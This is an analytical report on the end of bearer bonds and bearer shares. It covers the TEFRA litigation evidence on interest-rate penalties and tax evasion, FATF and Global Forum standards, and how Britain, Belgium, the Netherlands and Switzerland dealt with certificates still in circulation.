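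Some of these changes might have happened without TEFRA. Michigan's treasurer testified that the municipal market would probably have moved to registered book entry on its own. *Brief for the Defendant* (Fried, Durney and colleagues, 1987), the Treasury's argument to the Supreme Court, notes that most large companies had switched to registered bonds long before the law, largely because they were easier to handle. If municipal issuers would have followed, TEFRA only brought the costs and savings forward by some years.

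### The dispute over interest rates

Even a small rise in interest rates would have cost far more than the extra administration. South Carolina initially claimed that registration would add 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) to its interest rate. By the time of the hearings, the plaintiffs put the increase at 5 to 15 basis points. On the $83 billion of bonds issued in 1983, this would come to between $42 million and $125 million a year.

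In theory, investors preferred bearer bonds and would demand higher interest on registered ones. Ideally, economists would have tested this by comparing new bearer bonds with otherwise identical new registered bonds, but TEFRA had ended the issuing of new bearer bonds.

Leonard and another Harvard professor, John Meyer, looked instead at the resale market, where older bearer bonds still traded alongside registered ones. They took asking prices on three dates from the Blue List, a daily catalogue of municipal bonds for sale. They paired bearer and registered bonds with similar credit risk, so that the difference in yield (the return a buyer would earn at the asking price) might reflect whether a bond was bearer or registered. The bonds in a pair could still differ in interest rate and maturity, so Leonard and Meyer adjusted for this in three ways. They had most confidence in the method that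 also allowed for capital gains tax.

| Date of prices | Pairs in the original sample | First estimate of the penalty | Estimate after correcting a tax error | Pairs left after removing disputed bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 1983 | 16 | 28 basis points | 27 basis points | 6 |
| 31 May 1985 | 22 | 12 basis points | 6 basis points | 17 |
| 22 August 1985 | 27 | 13 basis points | 6 basis points | 16 |

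The tax error was assuming that investors who paid more than face value for a bond could deduct the loss when it matured. Correcting it halved the penalty in both 1985 samples. Neither new result was significant at the usual 5 percent level on the more refined of Leonard and Meyer's two statistical tests.

The samples also included bonds that should have been excluded, such as callable bonds, which the issuer can repay early. This affects what a buyer will pay. Leonard and Meyer removed five pairs with callable bonds from the 1983 sample, and the estimate fell from 28 to 21 basis points. They put the pairs back when they corrected the tax error, and Roberts could not establish why.

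Eleven of the 65 registered bonds dated from before TEFRA. Registered municipal bonds were rare then and slow to transfer, so they sold at a discount unrelated to the new law. Including these eleven made the penalty look larger. Neither side recalculated the results with all the disputed bonds removed.

Asking prices were a further weakness, since they show what a dealer hoped to get. Two dealers' asking prices for identical bonds implied yields 75 basis points apart in one case and 22 basis points apart in another. Both gaps were larger than the effect Leonard and Meyer were trying to measure.

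The Treasury's main study had a different flaw. Puglisi and Ingram Olkin, a Stanford statistician, compared what issuers paid on 4,220 new bearer issues from January 1981 to June 1983 and on 2,377 new registered issues from July 1983 to April 1985. They allowed for credit ratings, maturities and other influences using regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The results implied that registered bonds cost issuers less for almost every kind of issue.

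But every bearer bond in the study came from the earlier period and every registered bond from the later one. The regression could adjust for differences in credit rating, but the value investors placed on a good rating had also changed between the two periods, as had the effect of maturity. The study could not separate these changes from the effect of registration.

The Treasury also commissioned a study of matched pairs in the resale market, but it was worse than the plaintiffs' study. It attributed about ten pairs of bonds to the wrong power authority and matched top-rated insured bonds with uninsured bonds rated much lower. The plaintiffs corrected the errors they had found and argued that the study showed a penalty of 8.5 basis points. The Treasury's experts then abandoned it. Roberts replied that the plaintiffs' study was already unreliable and that a less careful study could not corroborate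 it.

He gave more weight to people who traded the bonds. Richard Tauber of Morgan Guaranty Trust, a witness for the plaintiffs, had asked his bank's traders about the penalty. Tauber put it at 20 to 25 basis points in July 1983 and no more than 5 in January 1986, and said it was still shrinking. He thought buyers had at first been unsure how to value registered bonds and what they would sell for later.

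The Treasury called witnesses from three other firms, who said that no general penalty remained, though one allowed for a possible exception in some Florida issues. Two said that traders no longer asked which form a bond was in. New Jersey's treasurer testified that a penalty existed, but his assistant treasurer had told him in a February 1985 memo that investors were paying no premium for bearer bonds.

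The plaintiffs objected that traders rarely see perfectly matched bonds, and that a gap of 5 to 15 basis points could easily be lost in daily price movements. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that the gap was exactly zero, but it is less convincing as a reason why traders would miss a lasting gap of 25 basis points, which dealers would have had good reason to notice. Roberts concluded only that the plaintiffs had not proved a penalty of 5 to 15 basis points, not that registration cost nothing.

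The lack of a clear premium for bearer bonds is also weak evidence of how many people used them to evade tax. Banks owned about 42 percent of municipal bonds, and property and casualty insurers another 15 to 16 percent. These institutions did not want to handle certificates and clip coupons. According to Fried and colleagues, individuals directly held only about 10 to 12 percent. Billions of dollars of old bearer bonds were still in circulation, so someone who wanted anonymity could buy one from an owner who did not care about it. Tax evaders would have paid a noticeable premium only if they had wanted more bearer bonds than other investors were willing to sell.

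Roberts also argued that proving a premium would not have helped the states. The plaintiffs had offered little explanation for it except that some older, wealthy investors liked clipping coupons. He thought tax evaders were the more likely source, and that states had no constitutional right to borrow at lower rates made possible by their bonds' usefulness to criminals. He had no data on investors' motives either, so his view about tax evaders was a judgement about plausibility.

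### How much evasion did it stop?

No state or local government issued bearer bonds under TEFRA, but the law's effect on tax evasion is much less clear. Nobody had quantified how much income, estate, gift or capital gains tax people evaded using bearer municipal bonds. The Treasury gave the governors a confidential IRS investigation into the use of bearer bonds to conceal income, but the investigation never became part of the evidence.

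The Treasury relied instead on three criminal cases:

- In *United States v. J.B. Hanauer & Co.* (1984), the IRS found that one office of a New Jersey bond firm had bought more than $12 million of bearer municipal bonds with customers' cash, most of it untaxed income.
- *United States v. Cornelius Gallagher* (1972) ended in the conviction of a US congressman who had hidden more than $300,000 of taxable income in bearer municipal bonds.
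- In *United States v. Genser* (1978), an appeal decision, the defendants were businessmen who had concealed more than $2 million through about 100 bond transactions over five years.

These cases show that people could hide large sums in bearer bonds, but not how often they did so. All three came from New Jersey because the investigators who testified had worked there, and Roberts had no evidence on whether the state was typical. Investigators also uncovered all three schemes despite the bearer form, and a list of prosecutions would leave out the most successful evaders.

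There was better evidence of how a register could help an investigation. When the IRS cannot find the source of someone's income, it can compare the person's wealth at the start and end of a tax period and ask what paid for the increase. A man who has declared a modest income but owns $500,000 of bearer bonds can claim he bought them decades ago, and the IRS may be unable to disprove this. If the bonds are registered, the transfer agent's records give some indication of when he acquired them. The same records can help establish what a dead person owned.

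However, the IRS did not automatically receive most of this information. Payers did not have to report interest on municipal bonds, because it was tax-exempt. Brokers had to report customers' sales whether the bonds were bearer or registered. Transfer agents reported redemptions but not transfers, although Treasury and IRS officials believed existing law allowed them to require reports of transfers too. The registers were also scattered among many transfer agents, so an investigator had to know whom to investigate and which bond that person owned before finding the right register. Registration was therefore more useful for confirming existing suspicions than for identifying new suspects.

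Registration was more useful for company bonds than for municipal bonds, because company bond interest was taxable and payers had to report it to the IRS under the recipient's name. Congress had expected most of the gains in reporting to come from taxable bonds. South Carolina's lawsuit challenged the law only as it applied to municipal bonds, where these gains were smallest.

### Would evaders just use something else?

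The plaintiffs argued that a determined evader could get around registration. Dishonest brokers were central to the Hanauer scheme and had broken several laws, including the requirement to report large cash transactions. The plaintiffs said such brokers could also hide a customer's income in registered bonds.

Roberts accepted that this was possible but pointed out that it would require at least one more crime. With bearer bonds, the brokers could take the cash and hand over the certificates, but with registered bonds they would also have to falsify the ownership record. A false entry adds to their risk because it stays in the transfer agent's files, where investigators can find it.

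An owner could also register a bond in a nominee's name. Roberts acknowledged that this was an imperfection in the law, and made a similar concession about private sales that bypassed the transfer agent. But a transfer required a guarantee that the seller's signature was genuine and detailed information about the owner, which made it much harder to sell without a broker. Using a nominee is also risky, because the nominee may talk to investigators or keep the money.

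The broadest objection was that evaders could switch to gold, antiques, stamps or coins, which people could also move and sell without reporting to the IRS. Roberts answered that few of these assets had all the advantages of a bearer municipal bond. One of the plaintiffs' own economists had described the bonds as easy to carry and hide, able to absorb large amounts of cash, and easy to sell at published prices. They also paid tax-free interest, which none of the substitutes did.

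That interest matters more the longer someone wants to hide the money. A person who moved $1 million from bonds paying 7 percent into gold would give up $70,000 a year, though a rise in the price of gold might make up for it. Over twenty years this is a serious loss for someone concealing business profits or an inheritance, but it matters much less to a criminal who needs to store cash for a few weeks. Registration therefore probably deterred long-term tax evasion more than it deterred the use of bonds as a substitute for cash.

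Roberts's argument gives good reason to think that registration made hiding money harder and less profitable. It does not show how much less money people hid, and nobody at the hearings had measured how much had moved into other assets. Evaders also had little need to switch yet, because in 1986 anyone could still buy an old bearer bond, the closest substitute for a new one, and hold it until it matured.

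## How did bearer shares become unacceptable under international standards?

The United States could end bearer bonds through its own tax code because issuers wanted tax benefits that only Congress could give. No single government could do the same for bearer shares, because someone who wanted an anonymous company could set it up in any country that still allowed such shares. The pressure to abolish them came from groups of governments, mainly through FATF.

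### How FATF influences national law

The G7 countries created FATF at their Paris summit in 1989, and by early 2000 it had 26 member countries, according to Agence Europe's *Austria to abolish anonymous savings accounts* (2000). FATF and its regional sister bodies now reach more than 200 countries and territories. No treaty gives FATF the power to make law. Governments agree to put its recommendations into their own laws in whatever way suits their legal systems, and no court can enforce the recommendations against a country that refuses.

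Governments check on each other through mutual evaluations. Assessors from other countries or international organisations study a country's laws, visit to see how officials apply them, and write a report. They rate the laws against each of FATF's 40 recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and separately judge how well the system works in practice. For FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), the International Monetary Fund led a team that visited Austria in June and July 2025.

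A country with poor results can end up on FATF's "grey list", a public list of countries that FATF monitors more closely while they fix agreed problems. FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June 2026, and Plenitude's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026) advised firms to update their country risk lists to match. Much of the penalty therefore comes from private businesses. Banks ask customers from listed countries more questions, which can make payments slower and more expensive.

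Being listed as uncooperative by FATF could quickly change policy in a small financial centre. In June 2000 FATF listed Liechtenstein and fourteen other countries. Liechtenstein's banks managed about €73 billion, so they had a lot of business to lose, and the country abolished anonymous bank accounts, according to European Report's *Financial Services*.

### The Austrian savings passbooks

FATF also put pressure on its own members. Its dispute with Austria was over anonymous savings passbooks, booklets that recorded the balance of a savings account and were effectively bearer assets. The bank did not know who owned an anonymous passbook and paid whoever presented it, sometimes requiring a code word. An owner could give the money away by handing over the booklet.

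*Time* magazine reported that Austrian banks had 24 million anonymous passbook accounts, about three times the country's population, and took this as a clear sign that foreigners used them too. That is possible, but one saver could also have owned several passbooks. The best evidence of abuse came from FATF's July 1997 evaluation, which Grossey quoted in *Austria comes clean*. The evaluators wrote that people had laundered money through passbooks in several cases, although other methods were more common. They also found that the passbooks violated FATF's Recommendation 10, which at the time was that banks should not keep anonymous accounts.

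Austria still had its passbooks in February 2000, when FATF threatened to suspend its membership on 15 June unless it changed the system. Within weeks the government promised to act within three months. It introduced legislation in June, and the new rules took effect on 1 November. The Austrian bankers' association explained them in *Finanzplatz Österreich* (2002), an article in the magazine *Private*.

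| What a customer wanted to do | 1 November 2000 to 30 June 2002 | From 1 July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new passbook | Only with identification | Only with identification |
| Pay money into an old anonymous passbook | Only with identification | Only with identification |
| Withdraw money from an old anonymous passbook | No identification needed | Only with identification |
| Give an old anonymous passbook to someone else | Allowed, and free of gift tax | Forbidden until the holder had identified themselves to the bank |

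If nobody came forward by the deadline, the bank marked the account and kept paying the agreed interest, but released no money until the holder showed official photo identification. Austria did not have to search for the owners or confiscate their savings, because the holder, as with a bearer bond, eventually had to go to the institution that owed the money.

The government also made the change easier for savers to accept. Only the bank learned the owner's name, and it could pass customer data to the authorities only in criminal, tax-crime or inheritance proceedings. Banks already deducted tax from interest, and this deduction settled both income and inheritance tax. Banks no longer had to notify the tax office when a passbook's owner died.

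Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy US Treasury Secretary, called the outcome "a clear demonstration of FATF resolve and credibility". He was probably right that the threat mattered, since criticism in 1997 had not ended the passbooks, while a deadline with a penalty produced a promise within weeks. But the European Commission was also taking Austria to the European Court of Justice over the same accounts, and Austria had just elected a new government, so it is unclear from this case what FATF would have achieved alone.

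### From a general duty to a ban

FATF approached bearer shares more cautiously at first. In 2003 it recommended that countries whose companies could issue them take "appropriate measures" against money laundering and be able to show that the measures were adequate. It did not specify the measures, so a country could keep bearer shares and argue that its existing controls were good enough.

In 2012 FATF moved bearer shares to Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, and added a list of options for countries. CFATF's *Recommendation 24*, a copy published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, lists four. A country could prohibit bearer shares, convert them into registered shares, or immobilise them with a regulated financial institution or professional intermediary. It could also let them circulate if shareholders with a controlling interest notified the company and the company recorded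 their identity.

The fourth option was much weaker than the others. Smaller shareholders could remain anonymous, and the company depended on controlling shareholders to identify themselves. If one of them sold the certificates, the company's record would be wrong until the buyer notified it. FATF also introduced the list with the words "for example", so countries could propose something else.

FATF's advice on bearer shares became stricter before its rule did. In a report on best practice, it listed forbidding or immobilising bearer shares among the elements of an effective system, according to Mondaq's *FATF publish report on best practice on beneficial ownership for legal persons*. FATF then spent two years reviewing Recommendation 24 and adopted a new version on 4 March 2022.

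FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) reported that mutual evaluations had found countries generally ineffective at preventing the misuse of companies, and that there had been widely publicised failures. This was an argument for better information about company owners in general, and the statement gave no figures on how much of the problem involved bearer shares.

Under the current text of *The FATF Recommendations* (2012), countries "should not permit legal persons to issue new bearer shares or bearer share warrants". Legal persons are companies and similar entities, and a bearer share warrant is a certificate that entitles whoever holds it to shares. Countries must also have existing bearer shares converted or immobilised within a reasonable time. FATF last updated the text in June 2026, but the change it announced in *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026* concerned humanitarian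 aid under Recommendation 6, on sanctions.

Notification remains only as a temporary measure. Until a share is converted or immobilised, its holder must notify the company, and the company must record the holder's identity, before the holder can exercise any rights. This applies to every holder, however small the stake. In its 2021 *Revisions to Recommendation 24*, FATF had raised the idea of a stricter rule, under which holders could not exercise any rights until their shares were converted or immobilised.

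### Which shares the ban covers

FATF sought to abolish only some of the instruments that the law calls bearer shares. In its first consultation, in the summer of 2021, it asked whether countries should prohibit new physical bearer shares "without any traceability". It then published a draft. In a second consultation, which closed on 3 December 2021, it asked whether its definition was clear enough to spare traceable and legitimate instruments and, if not, how to reduce the undue controls on them.

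The final definition covers paper certificates that give whoever possesses them ownership in a company, and "any other similar instruments without traceability". It excludes electronic and registered shares whose owner can be identified. It also excludes instruments that give only a right to subscribe for shares on set conditions, until the holder exercises that right.

Under FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, published in March 2023, France's paperless "bearer" shares fall outside the ban because a custodian records each one under the name of its owner or a nominee. French registered shares differ mainly in that the company keeps the record itself. Since 2017 French law has also allowed registered securities on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties maintain jointly, and FATF mentions this without objection.

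FATF accepts even paper bearer certificates in "very limited circumstances". For example, a certificate can be acceptable if a central depository holds it permanently, investors cannot demand their own certificates, and the law lets the company trace its shareholders through the chain of intermediaries. FATF also exempts bearer shares in listed companies if stock exchange rules or the law ensure adequate disclosure of who owns them.

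FATF's definition of a bearer share therefore depends only on whether the share can be traced. It does not depend on whether anyone can freeze the share, or whether an honest buyer takes it free of earlier claims. In practice tracing and freezing often go together, because a custodian that knows the owner can usually also refuse a transfer.

### Methods and deadlines

The conversion methods in the 2023 guidance depend on whether an intermediary holds the shares. If none does, a country can require the holder to deposit them with a supervised intermediary, which must then identify the beneficial owner, or require the company to change its bylaws to allow only registered shares. If an intermediary holds the shares, the country can require it to identify the beneficial owner or to replace the shares with electronic or registered ones.

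FATF calls all four of these conversion, but two of them leave the share in bearer form and rely on an intermediary to know who owns it. Those two are closer to immobilisation, for which FATF wants a supervised custodian. The custodian must fully identify the bearer when it takes the certificates, keep a record, and give the authorities timely access to that record.

FATF suggested that a reasonable deadline "could be about two years", allowing for the time a country needs to change its laws. It pointed to France and Switzerland, which had each given holders 18 months. Swiss law then automatically converted most remaining bearer shares. In France, holders who missed the deadline lost their votes, and companies eventually had to sell the shares.

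FATF wanted every country to impose a penalty of this kind. A holder who has done nothing by the end of the period should lose some or all of a shareholder's rights, and the country may eventually cancel the shares. Without a penalty, a holder who did not need to vote or collect dividends could keep the certificate indefinitely.

The deadline for governments is looser. FATF expected them to start changing their laws as soon as it adopted the new text, but decided to assess them against it only from its fifth round of mutual evaluations. A country evaluated late in the round can therefore delay for years before anyone rates it on the new rule.

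### Objections to the new standard

FATF said responses to its consultations showed strong support for stricter standards and a need for more guidance. Some transparency campaigners thought FATF had been too lenient about existing bearer shares. In *FATF recommendation 24*, Open Ownership welcomed the ban on new bearer shares, whose ownership it considered essentially impossible to verify, but saw a gap in the treatment of existing ones.

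*Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), Tax Justice Network's response to the draft guidance, objected that the draft still let lawyers or banks hold the ownership information for existing bearer shares and hand it over only when the authorities asked. FATF had reformed Recommendation 24 because records held by companies and intermediaries had proved insufficient, and it now wanted a public register or something equally efficient. Tax Justice Network argued that it made no sense to keep an "obsolete" method for one of the biggest risks to transparency.

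FATF kept this route in the final guidance, but insisted on supervised custodians and timely access. The guidance partly answers the complaint, because the custodian should not be the only source of ownership information. A company with immobilised bearer shares must still find out who its beneficial owners are, and a public body or an equally efficient alternative must also hold this information. FATF also states that intermediaries' records alone do not count as such an alternative.

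This only partly answers the objection. Countries may set a threshold for who counts as a controlling shareholder, such as 25 percent of the company. If several people each hold immobilised shares below the threshold, their names may appear only in the custodian's files. An investigator would then need to know which custodian to ask, as with the scattered bond registers in the United States.

### The Global Forum on tax transparency

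A second group of governments, the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, was asking for similar changes for a different reason. The Forum, which the OECD hosts, checks whether a tax authority can tell a foreign counterpart who owns a company or an account. Element A.1 of its standard therefore requires countries that allow bearer shares to have a way to identify the shares' owners. The Forum suggests using a custodian as one option.

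The Forum did not require a ban, so its test was less demanding than FATF's has been since 2022, but it began reviewing countries against this test in 2010, when FATF still had only the general duty of 2003. Like FATF, the Forum relies on peer reviews and published ratings. A poor rating can also help put a country on the European Union's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. The Forum's influence on Switzerland is clear from the full title of the Swiss law on bearer shares, which describes the law as implementing the Global Forum's recommendations.

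The reviews continue after a country has changed its laws. In a monitoring report for 2023 and 2024, the OECD followed up on five earlier recommendations to Austria, including one to monitor how its register of beneficial owners was working. It found that Austria had provisionally dealt with one of the five and was still working on three, and that the fifth no longer mattered much.

### What recent evaluations found

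Bearer shares are only one part of Recommendation 24, which also covers company registers, nominees, verification and cooperation with foreign authorities. A country can therefore get a poor rating after abolishing bearer shares, or a fairly good one while some remain. Older ratings also reflect looser rules. FATF's *Austria’s progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* raised Austria's rating from partially to largely compliant in 2018, when countries could still choose from the 2012 options.

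The first results from the fifth round are mixed. In April 2026 FATF reported notable improvements in the transparency of beneficial ownership in Austria. That month it also judged Italy's defences against illicit finance broadly effective, but criticised Italy for blocking access to its national database of beneficial owners. According to *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026), even law enforcement could not use the database.

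## How did countries deal with bearer shares already in circulation?

Countries can stop companies from issuing new bearer shares with one sentence of legislation. Britain did so on 26 May 2015 through section 84 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*. Existing certificates were harder to deal with because the company usually did not know who had them and so could not ask for them back. The United States could wait for old bearer bonds to mature, but shares have no maturity date, so waiting would not take them out of circulation.

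Governments therefore made holders come to the company. Typically, the law bans new issues and gives holders a deadline to exchange their certificates for registered shares. Holders who miss it can no longer vote or collect dividends. This puts pressure on investors who want income, but much less on people who use a company to hide their ownership of a house and don't need dividends. So under most laws, the company or the state eventually converts, sells or cancels the remaining shares without the holder's cooperation. Countries differed mainly in how long they waited to do this and how much of the shares' value latecomers could still recover.

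### Why Britain chose abolition over custody

British bearer shares were technically "share warrants to bearer". The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS), which prepared the 2015 law, found in its *Final impact assessments part A companies transparency and trust* (2014) that 1,233 of the country's 3.19 million companies, or 0.04 percent, had issued them. About 787 of those companies were trading and the rest were dormant.

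BIS also wrote to these companies. In an initial sample of 459, bearer shareholders owned 99 percent of the companies outright. Bearer shares in Britain were therefore mostly a way to own a whole company without appearing on its register, and were rarely traded by outside investors. Some firms that set up companies for clients promoted this secrecy when advertising "UK bearer shares companies". BIS worried that Britain would attract more of this business because other places, including the Cayman Islands, had already prohibited bearer shares.

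Before 2015, British ministers could order an investigation into who owned a company's bearer shares and, if the investigation failed, effectively freeze the shares. But investigations were slow and expensive, and the police could not use these powers without disclosing confidential information. The Global Forum on tax transparency had told Britain either to find a reliable way to identify the holders or to eliminate the shares. At the G8 summit in June 2013, the government promised to act.

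BIS compared abolishing bearer shares with keeping them but requiring a bank to hold the certificates. It estimated that over ten years abolition would cost £1.26 million and custody £9.01 million. The large costs of abolition would be one-off, including about £840,000 in legal fees for converting the shares. Custody would cost less to set up, but the banks' work would cost £900,000 a year, so abolition would be cheaper overall from the second year. For each of the 1,233 companies, abolition would cost about £1,000 in total, and custody about £730 a year.

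These rough figures are based on a survey of 600 companies, and BIS discarded part of the sample because so many respondents gave either very high estimates or zero. BIS also put no value on the crime that either option would prevent, partly because of how the police record their data. The assessment is good evidence that abolition would cost less than custody, but it cannot show that the benefits of either would exceed the cost.

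### One certificate, month by month

Schedule 4 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* set out what would happen to each existing certificate. Suppose a company is worth £1 million and has 1,000 shares, which it originally sold at their face value of £1 each. Registered shareholders own 800, and an unknown person has a certificate for the other 200, which are worth about £200,000.

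- On 26 May 2015 the ban takes effect. The holder can now hand in the certificate and have their name entered in the company's register. The company then has two months to prepare ordinary share certificates.
- By late June 2015 the company must notify the holder of this right and of the consequences of ignoring it. Because it may have no address, it publishes the notice in the *Gazette*, the official newspaper, and on its website if it has one. It must also use any channel through which it normally reaches the holder.
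- After 26 December 2015 the holder cannot vote, collect dividends or sell. Any transfer of the certificate is void.
- By late January 2016 the company must publish a second notice.
- On 26 February 2016 the right to hand in the certificate expires.
- In March 2016 the company pays a dividend of £2 a share. It puts the holder's £400 into a separate account that earns interest.
- By late May 2016 the company must ask a court to cancel the certificate and the 200 shares. It has to tell the registrar of companies immediately and notify the holder within 14 days.
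- On 1 June 2016, say, the court makes the order. Within 14 days the company pays the court the £200 face value of the shares and the £400 dividend, with interest.
- From 1 December 2016 to 1 June 2019 the former holder can ask the court for this money, but only by showing exceptional circumstances that justify the delay. The government's explanatory notes suggested serious illness as an example.

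The holder has lost shares worth £200,000 and can recover little more than £600 at best. The other shareholders gain almost all the lost value, because their 800 shares now represent the whole company and rise from £1,000 to about £1,250 each. If the company becomes insolvent within three years of the cancellation, its liquidator can claim the £200. Anything still unclaimed after the three years goes to the government.

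The rule on transfers in December also ended the protection of honest buyers. A court in the 1860s would have let someone who bought a stolen bearer bond in good faith keep it, but someone who paid for this certificate in January 2016 acquired nothing, even if they hadn't heard of the new law.

Parliament made the company's officers, rather than the holder, criminally liable if the company failed to publish the notices, apply to the court or pay in the money. This was practical because the authorities could find the directors of a British company but not the person with the certificate. The Act also made it an offence to apply for voluntary dissolution while a certificate was outstanding, so the company could not avoid the work by closing down.

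### A company that missed every deadline

The procedure depended on directors knowing about it, and some did not. In February 2022 the High Court dealt with a company that had taken none of the required steps (Falk 2022, *In the Matter of Waterside Nursery Limited*). Waterside owned the land under a plant nursery, and its income came from the rent. In January 2000 it had issued one bearer certificate for all 1,000 of its shares, and its director, James Finlayson, had handed it to the trustee of a Guernsey trust. Finlayson was also the trust's only beneficiary.

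From 2001, Waterside's filings wrongly described the trustee as a registered shareholder. The registrar therefore had no record of a bearer certificate at Waterside and did not include it when pursuing companies that had bearer certificates. Finlayson discovered the problem only in 2021, when he took advice about transferring the shares.

By then the law had suspended every vote in the company for more than five years. Nobody could sell the shares or pass a shareholders' resolution. The company could not cancel the shares in the ordinary way either, because that requires a resolution and must leave at least one share in existence. Waterside asked for a suspended cancellation order, which gives the holder two more months to hand in the certificate before the shares are cancelled. Courts must make this order when the company did not give proper notice and the holder had not learned of the law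 in some other way.

The company should have applied by May 2016, and earlier judges had disagreed about whether a late application counted. A court registrar had allowed one in 2016. In 2021 another judge refused one from a company called Charles Stanley because the Act required companies to meet the time limits. Charles Stanley, whose bearer certificates represented 0.16 percent of its capital, cancelled the shares by the ordinary method instead.

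Falk allowed Waterside's application. She reasoned that Parliament had already made the officers liable to prosecution for lateness, and had not said that the court lost its power. Refusing would leave the shares "in limbo", neither registered nor cancelled, when the Act was meant to get rid of them. It would also punish holders for a company's failure to warn them. She acknowledged that Finlayson, as director, was responsible for the failure and benefited from her decision through the trust, but she did not think this should change the meaning of the statute.

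The case also exposed a gap in the Act, which had no provision for a solvent company with no shares. If the trustee had failed to use the two extra months, the court order would have cancelled every share in Waterside. Such an outcome was a realistic possibility, since bearer shareholders owned nearly all the companies in BIS's sample outright.

### Belgium sold unclaimed securities

Belgium gave holders much more time. Its law of 14 December 2005 covered bearer securities in general, including bonds, and let owners convert them to registered or "dematerialised" form (a book entry in a securities account) until the end of 2013. Owners who delayed paid slightly more, because the government taxed conversions at 1 percent in 2012 and 2 percent in 2013, according to news.belgium.be's *Taxe de dématérialisation des titres au porteur* (2012).

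On 1 January 2014, Belgian law converted the remaining bearer securities and put them in the issuer's name. The owners were still unidentified, so issuers held securities that belonged to others. *Abolition of bearer securities* (2014), a guide by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, explains how issuers then disposed of them.

Between 1 January and 30 November 2015, each issuer had to offer the unclaimed securities for sale. It announced the sale in the official gazette and on the market operator's website, then sold listed securities on the stock market and others at public auction. Unlisted shares often have no market price, so if there had been no recent sales, the auctioneer based the opening target price on the company's net assets in its latest approved accounts. If shares remained unsold after the first round, at least four more rounds followed, unless all the shares sold sooner. The company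 could buy the shares itself.

Issuers paid the sale proceeds, minus some costs, to the Deposit and Consignment Office, a public body that holds money for others. They registered unsold securities in the Office's name, but the Office did not own them and could not exercise the rights attached to them. From 2016, holders could claim the money or the unsold securities by producing the old certificate or, if that was impossible, other proof of ownership. The Office first collected a fine of 10 percent of their value for each year or part of a year since the end of 2015.

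Suppose an issuer sold a holder's shares for €10,000. Ignoring the issuer's costs, the holder would have received €9,000 by applying in 2016, €5,000 in 2020 and €1,000 in 2024. From 1 January 2025 the fine was 100 percent, so the holder would have received nothing, even though the formal deadline was a year later. A holder whose shares had not been sold could still get them back in 2025, but only by paying their full value.

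On 1 January 2026 the remaining money became the property of the Belgian state. Unsold securities went to the state too, unless the issuer had asked by the end of 2025 to buy them back.

Belgium's central bank, the National Bank of Belgium, is a listed company, and holders of 513 of its shares had not come forward by the end of 2014. The bank began selling these shares on the stock market on 25 February 2015, according to a notice on its website. The buyers received the dividend and voting rights.

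The national sums were much larger. *Jaarverslag 2023*, the annual report of the Deposit and Consignment Office (Deposito- en Consignatiekas), recorded €181.4 million in the account for these securities at the start of 2023 and €179.5 million at the end. The Office collected €1.8 million in fines that year at a rate of 80 percent, which implies that people claimed securities worth about €2.2 million, or a little over 1 percent of the balance. If nobody had made any further claims, the state would have received the entire €179.5 million in 2026.

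The report does not say why so few people came forward. Some certificates had probably been lost or destroyed, and some heirs may not have known about theirs. A holder with €500 of shares might have decided that €100 was not worth the paperwork. Tax evaders could have stayed away to avoid questions about where the money came from, but the balance alone is not evidence that they did.

### The Netherlands gave latecomers five years

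The Dutch law kept the shares intact for longer. *Farewell to the bearer share* (Rank, 2026), a column by a Dutch professor of financial law, explains that companies with individual bearer certificates outside the securities-account system could change their articles of association to convert them by 31 December 2019. If a company did nothing, the law made the shares registered from that date. Holders then had to hand in their certificates before they could use their rights.

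If holders had not handed in or deposited their certificates by the end of 2020, their shares passed to the company on 1 January 2021 without compensation. For the next five years, the company could not sell or cancel the shares, and holders could exchange their old certificates for registered shares. That period ended on 1 January 2026, and the certificates are now worthless as shares.

A Dutch holder who came forward in December 2025 could still recover the whole shareholding, while a Belgian holder whose shares had been sold would have received nothing. By January 2026, neither could recover anything. The Dutch procedure gave someone who had been ill or had inherited a forgotten certificate a much better chance of recovering their shares than the British one did, but it also prevented companies from disposing of the shares for five years.

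The Swiss law of 2019 came closest to the Dutch model, with an 18-month deadline and automatic conversion. Shares still unclaimed became void in 2024. The law exempted listed companies and shares held through intermediaries.

| | United Kingdom | Belgium | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last date to convert and keep everything | 26 February 2016, unless the company gave no notice | 31 December 2013, with a small tax from 2012 | 31 December 2020 under the ordinary procedure | 18 months after the 2019 law took effect |
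| What happened to unclaimed shares | A court cancelled them | Issuers sold them in 2015 or transferred them to a public office | They passed to the company for nothing in 2021 | The law made them registered |
| What a latecomer could recover | Face value and suspended dividends, in exceptional circumstances | Sale proceeds or unsold shares, after a fine of 10 percent a year | Replacement registered shares | Shares, until they became void |
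| End of the last claim period | Three years after cancellation | 31 December 2025, but the fine reached 100 percent a year earlier | 1 January 2026 | 2024 |
| Who gained from unclaimed shares | Mainly the other shareholders | The buyers, and the state as recipient of the proceeds | The company, and so its other shareholders | The company's other shareholders |
| Published scale | 1,233 companies had issued bearer shares | €179.5 million unclaimed at the end of 2023 | No national total | No national total |

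### Keeping the bearer form in custody

In the table, "no national total" means that the sources used here for the Dutch and Swiss laws give no figure. Either government may have published one.

Dutch law still lets a public limited company issue bearer shares, but only as one collective certificate that stays in custody. Investors trade the shares through securities accounts with an intermediary. Rank traces this arrangement to 2013, when holders of individual bearer certificates in the securities-account system could no longer transfer them by book entry. Luxembourg, Germany and Panama have also relied on custody. The British Virgin Islands began with custody and later switched to automatic conversion.

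Like conversion, custody stops certificates from passing from hand to hand, but the holder's name goes into the custodian's records instead of the company's register. The cost of custody probably depends on the type of company. When thousands of investors own a company's shares, one certificate in a depository can cover them all, and their brokers already keep accounts for them. A small private company saves little this way, because a bank has to store certificates and check customers for that company alone. Small private companies had issued most British share warrants, which may help to explain why BIS considered custody so expensive.

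### The property-rights objection

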